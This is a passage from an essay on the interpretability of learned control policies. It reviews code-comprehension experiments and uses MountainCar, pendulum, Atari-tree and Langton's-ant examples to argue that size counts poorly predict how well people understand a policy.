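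Developers judged the complexity of 30 Linux functions and tended to find the more regular ones simpler, with a correlation of −0.585 between regularity and judged complexity. The correlation with judged complexity was only 0.16 for lines of code. It was −0.29 for cyclomatic complexity, so functions with more branches tended to seem slightly simpler. This last result may not apply to ordinary code, because all 30 functions had unusually many branches.

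Jbara and Feitelson then ran an experiment with 64 computer science students. Each student received one of three versions of a function that finds the most frequent digits in a number. The regular version repeats nearly the same block for every digit, while the others use sorting or an array. Students had to say what the function did, fix eight bugs and add a feature. Scores were averaged over the three tasks, out of 100.

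| Version | Lines | Cyclomatic complexity | Regularity | Score | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 125 | 32 | 89.7% | 50.2 | 32.2 |
| Array | 29 | 6 | 36.5% | 39.4 | 27.7 |
| Sorting | 48 | 11 | 55.6% | 23.0 | 36.2 |

The regular version was more than four times as long as the array version, but students did at least as well with it. The difference in scores was not statistically significant (p = 0.764). Both groups did significantly better than the group with the sorting version. All three versions compute the same thing, so the differences come from how the function was written. However, the versions use different algorithms, so the repetition may not be the only cause.

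Compressed length may also be a better measure than line count. If the regularity figure is the share of the text that compression removes, compression leaves about 10 percent of the regular version, equivalent to 13 of its 125 lines. The same calculation gives 18 lines for the array version and 21 for the sorting version. These compressed lengths rank the versions in the same order as the students' scores, while the original line counts do not. Three versions are far too few to establish the pattern, but it would be easy to test on policies.

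In a second experiment, 39 students explained two image-processing functions, one in a regular version and the other in a shorter, irregular one. Students averaged 80.6 points on the first function they saw if it was regular and 47.8 if it was irregular. The gap was smaller on the second function (64.2 against 53.9), but the overall effect was significant (p = 0.001). The time students took did not differ significantly between versions.

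### How readers skip repetitions

Jbara and Feitelson, in *How programmers read regular code*, repeated this experiment with an eye tracker, using the same functions and 20 new participants. People again scored higher on the regular versions, with 80.2 points against 56.1 (p = 0.028). When the two functions were analyzed separately, the difference was significant for only one.

The eye tracker recorded how long people looked at each repetition. In a function with four repeated blocks, they spent 44 percent of this time on the first block and 27, 18 and 12 percent on the next three. In a function with eight, attention peaked at the second block and fell to 4 percent for the last. Attention rose again for the different code that followed, so people had not simply lost interest in the function.

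Jbara and Feitelson found that an exponential curve fitted the decline best. For the function with eight blocks, each block received about 78 percent as much time as the one before. Adding up the weights gives

1 + 0.78 + 0.78² + … + 0.78⁷ ≈ 3.9

so eight blocks took about as much attention as four would if people read every one as carefully as the first. For the function with four blocks, each block received about 67 percent as much time as the previous one, and the total is about 2.4. Jbara and Feitelson propose giving repeated code less weight in complexity metrics for this reason.

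The same idea could apply to decision trees. A reader who sees the pattern in the CartPole staircase doesn't need to study all eight angle comparisons equally closely, but each comparison adds one to the leaf count, even when it repeats the pattern.

Participants paid less attention to later blocks because the blocks were similar. But if one branch of a learned policy looks like the others and has the opposite action, a reader who skims it may miss the most important part of the policy. Neither experiment measured whether people overlook an odd block at the end of a repeated sequence.

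### From Java and C to a small policy language

The Java experiment suggests that, among programs of about 30 to 70 lines, line count is a weak predictor of how well a given person will understand them. Guo and colleagues' 59-line landing program falls within that range, so a paper shouldn't treat a difference of ten or twenty lines around that size as evidence of better interpretability. Larger differences may still matter, since a 300-line program is presumably harder to read than the three-line CartPole rule.

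A purpose-built language removes some of the difficulties of ordinary code. Scalabrino and colleagues show a four-line Java program that fetches a web cookie. Its names are clear, but a programmer who doesn't know the library can't tell what happens if the cookie is missing. Verma and colleagues' policy language has far fewer operations to learn. Once a reader knows what `fold` and `peek` do, program size might predict the remaining difficulty better than it does in Java. But someone who reads only one short policy may spend more time learning the language than reading the policy.

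In other ways, learned policies are probably harder to understand than the programs in these experiments. People wrote those programs, and readers could recognize familiar techniques in them. Jbara and Feitelson suggest that a sorting step helped participants understand one of the irregular image-processing functions. Searching for high rewards does not in itself favor policies that use familiar techniques or arrange similar branches in a regular pattern.

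The readers of a policy may also differ from the people in the Java and regularity experiments. Most of those participants were computer science students, while the reader of a control policy might be an engineer who understands the machine well but rarely programs. Feitelson argues in *From Code Complexity Metrics to Program Comprehension* that how individual developers perceive code may matter more than the code's characteristics. If this is also true of policies, researchers need to test policies with the people who will use them.

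The tasks differ too. Participants worked out what a piece of code returns, explained the code or changed it. None of these experiments asked them to predict a policy's closed-loop behaviour.

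## Small policies that stay opaque and large ones that stay legible

Some small policies are hard to understand and some large ones are easy, so a count does not always track how well people understand a policy. A search that minimizes a count tends to produce policies that are small but opaque.

### Nine numbers for MountainCar

In the MountainCar task, a car sits in a valley with an engine too weak to drive straight up the hill, so it has to rock back and forth to build up speed. Kohler and colleagues print a linear policy for this task. It gives each action a score and takes the action with the highest one. With descriptive names added, the scores are:

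```
push_left  =  0.969 * position - 30.830 * velocity + 0.575
coast      = -0.205 * position + 22.592 * velocity - 0.630
push_right = -0.763 * position +  8.237 * velocity + 0.054
```

This policy's formulas contain only nine constants and 27 AST nodes, compared with 76 nodes for the CartPole staircase tree. A reader can find the action for any state with a calculator. For example, at position −0.5, near the bottom of the valley, and velocity 0.01, the scores are −0.22, −0.30 and 0.52, so the policy pushes right.

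It is much harder to say what the policy does in general. In the first formula, the weight on velocity overstates its importance. It is about 32 times the weight on position, but the car's speed never exceeds 0.07, so velocity can contribute only about twice as much to the score as position can. The individual scores don't mean much either, because only the differences between them affect the action. Adding 100 × position to all three formulas would change every position weight without changing any action.

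Subtracting one formula from another gives a clearer rule. Pushing right beats pushing left if

velocity > 0.0133 + 0.0443 × position

At position −0.5, the threshold is −0.0088, so the policy pushes left only if the car is already rolling left faster than 0.0088. At position 0.2, on the right-hand slope, the threshold is 0.0222, so the policy pushes the car back to the left if it is climbing more slowly than that. The policy therefore mostly pushes the car the way it is already moving, except when it is climbing too slowly.

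This description contains none of the nine printed numbers. A reader comfortable with algebra can work it out from the formulas, while one who can only trace actions would have to try many states. Neither can tell from the formulas whether the car reaches the top, because that also depends on the slope and the engine.

### A hidden branch in a short formula

*Discovering symbolic policies with deep reinforcement learning* (2021) presents a method that searches for short formulas to use as policies. A neural network generates candidate formulas and is trained to produce a few excellent ones rather than a good average. For tasks that need several outputs, such as controlling a robot with several motors, the method starts from a trained network and replaces its outputs with formulas one at a time.

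Across eight tasks, the formulas had a better average rank and average reward than seven leading deep reinforcement learning algorithms. This is good evidence that short formulas can control things well. The paper also describes such policies as transparent and predictable, but that does not follow from a high reward.

Here is an invented formula for swinging a pendulum up and balancing it:

```
torque = -2 * s - w / c
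```

`s` and `c` are the sine and cosine of the pendulum's angle from upright, and `w` is its angular velocity. The formula has only 7 AST nodes, and anyone with a calculator can use it. But dividing by `c` makes the policy switch between two strategies, which is easy to miss. Above the horizontal, `c` is positive and the last term opposes the pendulum's motion, which steadies it. Below the horizontal, `c` is negative, so the term pushes with the motion and helps the pendulum swing up.

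The switch is also abrupt. If the motor's limit is 2 units in either direction and `w` is 0.1, the torque goes from one limit to the other within little more than one degree as the pendulum passes the horizontal.

A longer version gives the same torque in every state:

```
if c > 0
then -2 * s - w / abs(c)
else -2 * s + w / abs(c)
```

This longer version has 20 nodes, but it shows that there are two cases and which term differs between them. The score that Virgolin and colleagues fitted to survey answers doesn't reflect the problem with the short version. It gives that formula 76.2 points, almost the same as the 77.1 for the CartPole weighted sum, because it treats division like any other arithmetic operation.

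A robot with six motors needs six formulas. Each may be short enough to read, but the robot's movement depends on all six together.

### Trees over unnamed features

*ReShap* learns trees that play Atari games, but the trees don't test anything a player would recognize. A neural network, called the encoder, first turns the screen images into 16 numbers, F1 to F16, and the tree tests those. In one Ms. Pac-Man state, the path is:

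- F13 is above 0.81
- F7 is at most 1.97
- F11 is at most 20.08

The tree then chooses action 7. This leaf covers 76,141 recorded states, and the original network took action 7 in 99.7 percent of them.

A reader can follow this path in seconds, as participants in *ReShap*'s human study did with other states, but can't tell whether it concerns a nearby ghost, a wall, or a row of pellets. The reader therefore can't describe the strategy, recognize an unreasonable threshold, or guess what the policy would do in a different maze.

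Putting the path into words doesn't make it easier to understand. A language model wrote a "human-readable" explanation of this decision, which states that the agent took action 7 because F13 was above its threshold while F7 and F11 were below theirs. *ReShap* acknowledges that the features lack explicit meaning and proposes using models that handle both images and text to find better features.

The tree's node count also leaves out the encoder. A standard encoder of this type with 16 outputs has about 128,000 parameters, so omitting it is like omitting the body of `tipping_right` in the CartPole example, but on a much larger scale.

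The same method produces much clearer trees for LunarLander, where the state consists of physical quantities. One path there also has three tests, and it fires the main engine if the lander is falling faster than 0.05, its angular velocity is at most 0.02, and it is falling faster than 0.1. A reader can see that the purpose is to slow the descent and that the third test makes the first unnecessary. Path length doesn't reflect the difference in clarity, since both paths have three tests.

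### A two-case rule that runs for 10,000 steps

Langton's ant shows how unpredictable a very short rule can be. It is a mathematical toy rather than a learned policy, and it has no reward to maximize. The ant stands on an endless grid of white and black cells. It turns right on a white cell and left on a black one. The cell then changes colour, and the ant moves forward one cell. If the colour change counts as part of the environment, the policy is a tree with one test:

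```
if cell_is_white
then turn_right
else turn_left
```

On an all-white grid, the first four turns take the ant around a small square, back to its starting cell. That cell is now black, so the ant turns left. Gajardo, Moreira and Goles report in *Complexity of Langton's Ant* that the path is more or less symmetric for about 500 steps and then looks random for about 10,000. After that, the ant suddenly starts building a diagonal "highway", a pattern that repeats every 104 steps and carries it away forever.

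Anyone can work out the ant's next step at a glance, but at five seconds per step, 10,000 steps would take about 14 hours. According to *Explaining Emergence* (2023), a mathematician who had never seen the ant could not say where it ends up without simulating it step by step.

There are also theoretical limits on predicting the ant's path without simulating it. Gajardo and colleagues prove that the path can compute any logic circuit, given the right starting pattern. *How Long Can the Escaping Ant Be Confined?* (2026) explains that, as a result, determining whether the ant will ever visit a particular cell is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve in polynomial time. Some questions about the path are undecidable, which means that no program can answer them correctly in every case. Mathematicians have nevertheless proved that the ant eventually leaves any finite region. So we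 can learn some things about closed-loop behaviour without simulation, but we need a proof to do so.

Learned controllers are often easier to predict than the ant, because many of them have the job of correcting disturbances. If s is the current state, π(s) the policy's action and f the environment's response, the next state is

next state = f(s, π(s))

A reader who has only the policy knows π but not f. Suppose this reader slightly misjudges the starting state, and each step multiplies the error by a fixed factor. After 50 steps, a factor of 0.9 leaves only about 0.5 percent of the error, while a factor of 1.1 makes the error 117 times as large. The factor depends on the environment as well as the policy, so policies of the same size can be predictable in one environment and unpredictable in another.

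For LunarLander, *ReShap* imitates a trained network with a formula that multiplies eight physical quantities by fixed weights, adds a constant, and rounds the result to an action number. The formula has nine constants, like the MountainCar policy, and its variables have clear meanings. But when the formula controlled the lander, small errors built up until the lander crashed, and the return was −258.1 percent of the network's.

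Someone who can predict most of a policy's actions could still be wrong about the outcome, such as whether it lands safely. In another LunarLander comparison, a tree chose the same action as the network in 78.0 percent of states but earned 45.6 percent of the network's return. Logistic regression, which turns weighted sums into probabilities, matched the network in only 73.0 percent of states but earned 198.4 percent of the network's return. A few wrong actions at critical moments can matter more than many harmless mistakes.

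Kohler and colleagues also added up computing time over whole episodes and found the same trade-offs between reward and interpretability as with their single-step measure. This total still doesn't include the work of predicting the result.

### Rules that are too short

A tree can be easy to follow and still not give the reader enough information. Schaaf, Huber and Maucher (2019), in *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization*, trained neural networks so that small trees could imitate them more easily. They compared two trees that classify mushrooms as edible or poisonous, one with an average path length of 6.1 and one with a single test that checks whether the mushroom has no odour.

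Schaaf and colleagues prefer the larger tree because it shows which combinations of features lead to a prediction, whereas the smaller one gives hardly any information about the network. They judged this by looking at the trees and recommend testing it with users.

Their objection applies mainly to surrogates. If the one-test tree made the decisions itself, a reader would know exactly how it decides. They might still reject it as a way of choosing mushrooms to eat, but they would be objecting to its decisions, not to how easy those are to understand. A clearer example is a network in *ReShap* that took the same action in all 173,506 recorded Ms. Pac-Man states, so its tree is a single leaf, the smallest possible. Anyone can predict what this policy will do without learning anything about how to play the game.

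Very short trees can also depend more on chance. Schaaf and colleagues trained ten networks from different random starting points and compared the resulting trees. On data about Titanic survival, the trees all gave the same prediction for only 70 percent of passengers when the average path was 2.4 tests long, but for every passenger when it was 4.7. Someone reading one short tree might therefore mistake an effect of the random starting point for a fact about the passengers. The pattern was less clear on some other datasets.

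Experts sometimes reject short rules too. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a 1993 study in which Igor Kononenko showed medical experts the rules from a decision tree. The experts thought the rules were too short and preferred the explanations of a naive Bayes classifier, which weigh every attribute as evidence for or against a diagnosis. The two models also differed in format and content, so length may not be the whole reason. The experts may also have thought a rule was wrong if it left out symptoms they already considered important.

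Fürnkranz and colleagues distinguish comprehensibility from plausibility. A model is more comprehensible if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases, and more plausible if people are more likely to accept it. The rule "an animal with a trunk is an elephant" is easy to apply, but it leaves out that elephants are large, heavy and grey, so a longer description may be more satisfying.

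They tested plausibility by showing people 158 pairs of rules, each with a shorter and a longer rule that covered about the same number of cases. For example, one rule declares a mushroom edible because of its smell alone, while the other lists four conditions on its gills, stalk, ring and spores. This table gives the rank correlation between a rule's length and how plausible people found it:

| Subject of the rules | Correlation with length | p-value |
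|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 0.37 | < 0.001 |
| Quality of life in cities | 0.20 | 0.002 |
| Traffic accidents | 0.05 | 0.226 |
| Films | −0.01 | 0.837 |

So people preferred longer rules on two subjects and had no clear preference on the other two. Some may have misunderstood the word "and". In a second experiment, participants first had to show they understood that every condition in a rule must hold. The correlation for cities then disappeared, and the one for mushrooms fell to 0.28.

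People can also find a detailed statement more believable than a vague one for bad reasons. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people judge a statement more likely to be true when it has an added condition, although adding a condition can never make it more likely. A convincing description can even be a drawback for a safety reviewer, because it may make a fault easier to overlook. These results show that short rules are not always the most acceptable, but they do not show that short rules are harder to use.

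### Large policies that people can read

A long table of similar rows is often easy to use. Suppose a heating controller has a separate target temperature for each hour of the week, which makes 168 rows. As a tree with one leaf per hour, it has 167 tests and 335 nodes, and written as nested `if` statements it has an AST size of 836. Its 168 leaves are more than ten times the 16-leaf limit that Vos and Verwer set.

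In a table of target temperatures for all 168 hours of the week, a reader can still find the target for three o'clock on Tuesday in seconds and change it without affecting any other hour. If the table is laid out as a grid of days and hours, the reader can also see the daily pattern. But the reader can't keep all 168 values in mind and may miss a strange one on Sunday night, just as people skim the later blocks of regular code. The table also doesn't show how warm the house will get, because that depends on the weather and the boiler.

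Dividing a program into phases can help in a similar way. In the excerpt from Guo and colleagues' 59-line LunarLander policy, comments mark the three altitude phases, so a reader who wants to know what happens just before landing can go straight to the last one. Comparing the phases also shows that the policy lowers the limit on falling speed as the lander nears the ground. It fires the main engine if the lander is falling faster than 1.0 at high altitude, 0.5 at middle altitude or 0.2 near the ground.

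Comments beside the actions give their purpose, such as "correct tilt", which makes the program easier to discuss than the MountainCar formulas, even though it is many times longer. But the comments could be wrong. If a single `else` were missing, the low-altitude rules could apply at every height whenever no earlier rule had chosen an action. The program's size would barely change, and its comments would still describe three separate phases. Guo and colleagues did not test whether readers understand the program or notice such mistakes.

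Users may also prefer a larger tree if they know its attributes, as Alex Freitas argues in a position paper that Fürnkranz and colleagues cite for its criticism of model size as the only measure. For example, a driver might find six tests on speed and distance easier to understand than two tests on numbers from an encoder.

Familiarity may also explain the mixed results of Allahyari and Lavesson's experiment with students. As Fürnkranz and colleagues describe it, the students found larger models more understandable for data about labour agreements, which they were expected to know something about. They preferred smaller models for data about contact lenses, which they probably knew less about. This explanation is a reasonable guess, but there were only two datasets, and they differ in other ways too.

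### Why minimizing a count can make policies opaque

The cartoonist Randall Munroe joked about route directions that tell a driver to take every left turn except onto prime-numbered highways or streets named after presidents. Fürnkranz and colleagues use these directions as an example of a very compact description that is hard to understand. The directions are short because the driver has to check each road.

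A search that minimizes a count can exploit the same loophole. Let C be the length of the part of a policy that the count covers, and U the length of everything else, such as the digits of its constants, the code that computes its features and the bodies of its helpers. For a given language and behaviour, some shortest complete description exists. If its length is K, then

C + U ≥ K

At first, the search may reduce C by removing redundancy, such as a test whose two leaves give the same action. This is harmless because it moves nothing to U. But once C + U is close to K, the search can reduce C further only by increasing U or changing the policy's behaviour. For example, if K is 100 and U is 20, C can't go below 80. A new feature that puts another 60 units of code outside the count lets C fall to 20, although the complete policy is no shorter. The search isn't penalised for increasing U, so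 it will make this change as long as the reward doesn't fall.

The examples above show several places complexity can go. In the MountainCar policy, much of it is in the constants, and in the Ms. Pac-Man trees it is in the encoder. It can also move into the environment, as with the ready-made action "move directly towards goal" in Roth and colleagues' robot task. Langton's ant needs no memory of its own because the coloured cells record where it has been.

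Even if the search doesn't add anything, it doesn't favor features that people know. Suppose it can choose from 1,000 features, 10 of them familiar, and every feature is equally likely to provide the best single test. A one-test tree would then use a familiar feature only 1 percent of the time. A larger tree might reach the same reward by combining several familiar features, but a search that penalizes size would choose the smaller tree.

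The search can also simplify the behaviour. Schaaf and colleagues describe an earlier method that penalizes a neural network during training if the tree that imitates it has long paths. Their own method instead penalizes the network's weights, pushing most of them towards zero and keeping the rest from pointing in similar directions. This makes the network's boundaries easier to match with tests on one variable.

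With a strong penalty, the trees for the mushroom data had an average path length of 1.4 and agreed with their networks on practically every test case. With a weak penalty, the average path length was 14 and the agreement was 98 percent. The short trees could match their networks this closely because training had made the networks themselves simple. This can be useful, but it means that a smaller tree is partly a sign that the model does less.

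How much of this happens depends on what the search can change. If it can use only single-variable tests on a fixed list of named quantities, with thresholds rounded to one or two digits, it can add very little complexity that the count misses. Smaller policies will then mostly get less reward instead of becoming more obscure. Designers can still reintroduce the problem by adding convenient features or actions to the language. The argument provides no estimate of how often searches produce policies whose complexity the count misses.

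### When everything except size is equal

Defenders of size counts can reply that most of these comparisons are unfair. If two policies use the same language and named tests, and choose the same action in every state, the smaller one is usually easier to understand. Fürnkranz and colleagues largely agree. They call it obvious that a shorter model takes less effort to interpret than a more complex one of the same kind, just as a paragraph takes less time to read than a page.

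The MountainCar policy supports the reply. Subtracting the `push_left` formula from all three scores makes the `push_left` score 0, and the policy still chooses the same actions. The resulting policy is easier to use and smaller, with six constants instead of nine and 19 AST nodes instead of 27.

Most of the other cases change something besides size:

| Case | What differs besides size | Does it survive the reply? |
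|---|---|---|
| MountainCar formulas compared with a tree | The language | No |
| Short pendulum formula compared with the longer version | Only how the formula is written | Yes |
| Trees over unnamed features | The meaning of the tests | No |
| Langton's ant | There is no other policy to compare | Yes, against the claim that short policies are predictable |
| One-test mushroom tree | The behaviour | No |
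| Kononenko's medical experts | The format and the content | No |
| Longer rules that people find more plausible | The conditions, and possibly the cases covered | Only if the aim is acceptance |
| Larger tree with familiar attributes | The meaning of the tests | No |

A formula with a few sine waves, rounded to the nearest degree, might produce the same 168 temperatures as the heating table with far fewer nodes. Most people would still find it easier to look up a temperature in the table. As with the pendulum, the formula is shorter because it encodes a pattern that the reader then has to work out.

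Both examples are invented, but the experiments on regular code give them some support. The versions compared in those experiments differed in more than length, however. The tic-tac-toe programs from MIGO and MIPlain are weaker evidence against the reply because they use different primitives.

A few exceptions don't refute a claim about what is usually true, but the reply covers only a small share of the comparisons in policy papers. It applies when Vos and Verwer merge redundant leaves, since the tree keeps the same tests and actions, but not to the points on a reward-versus-size curve, which are different policies, or to a comparison between a formula and a tree.
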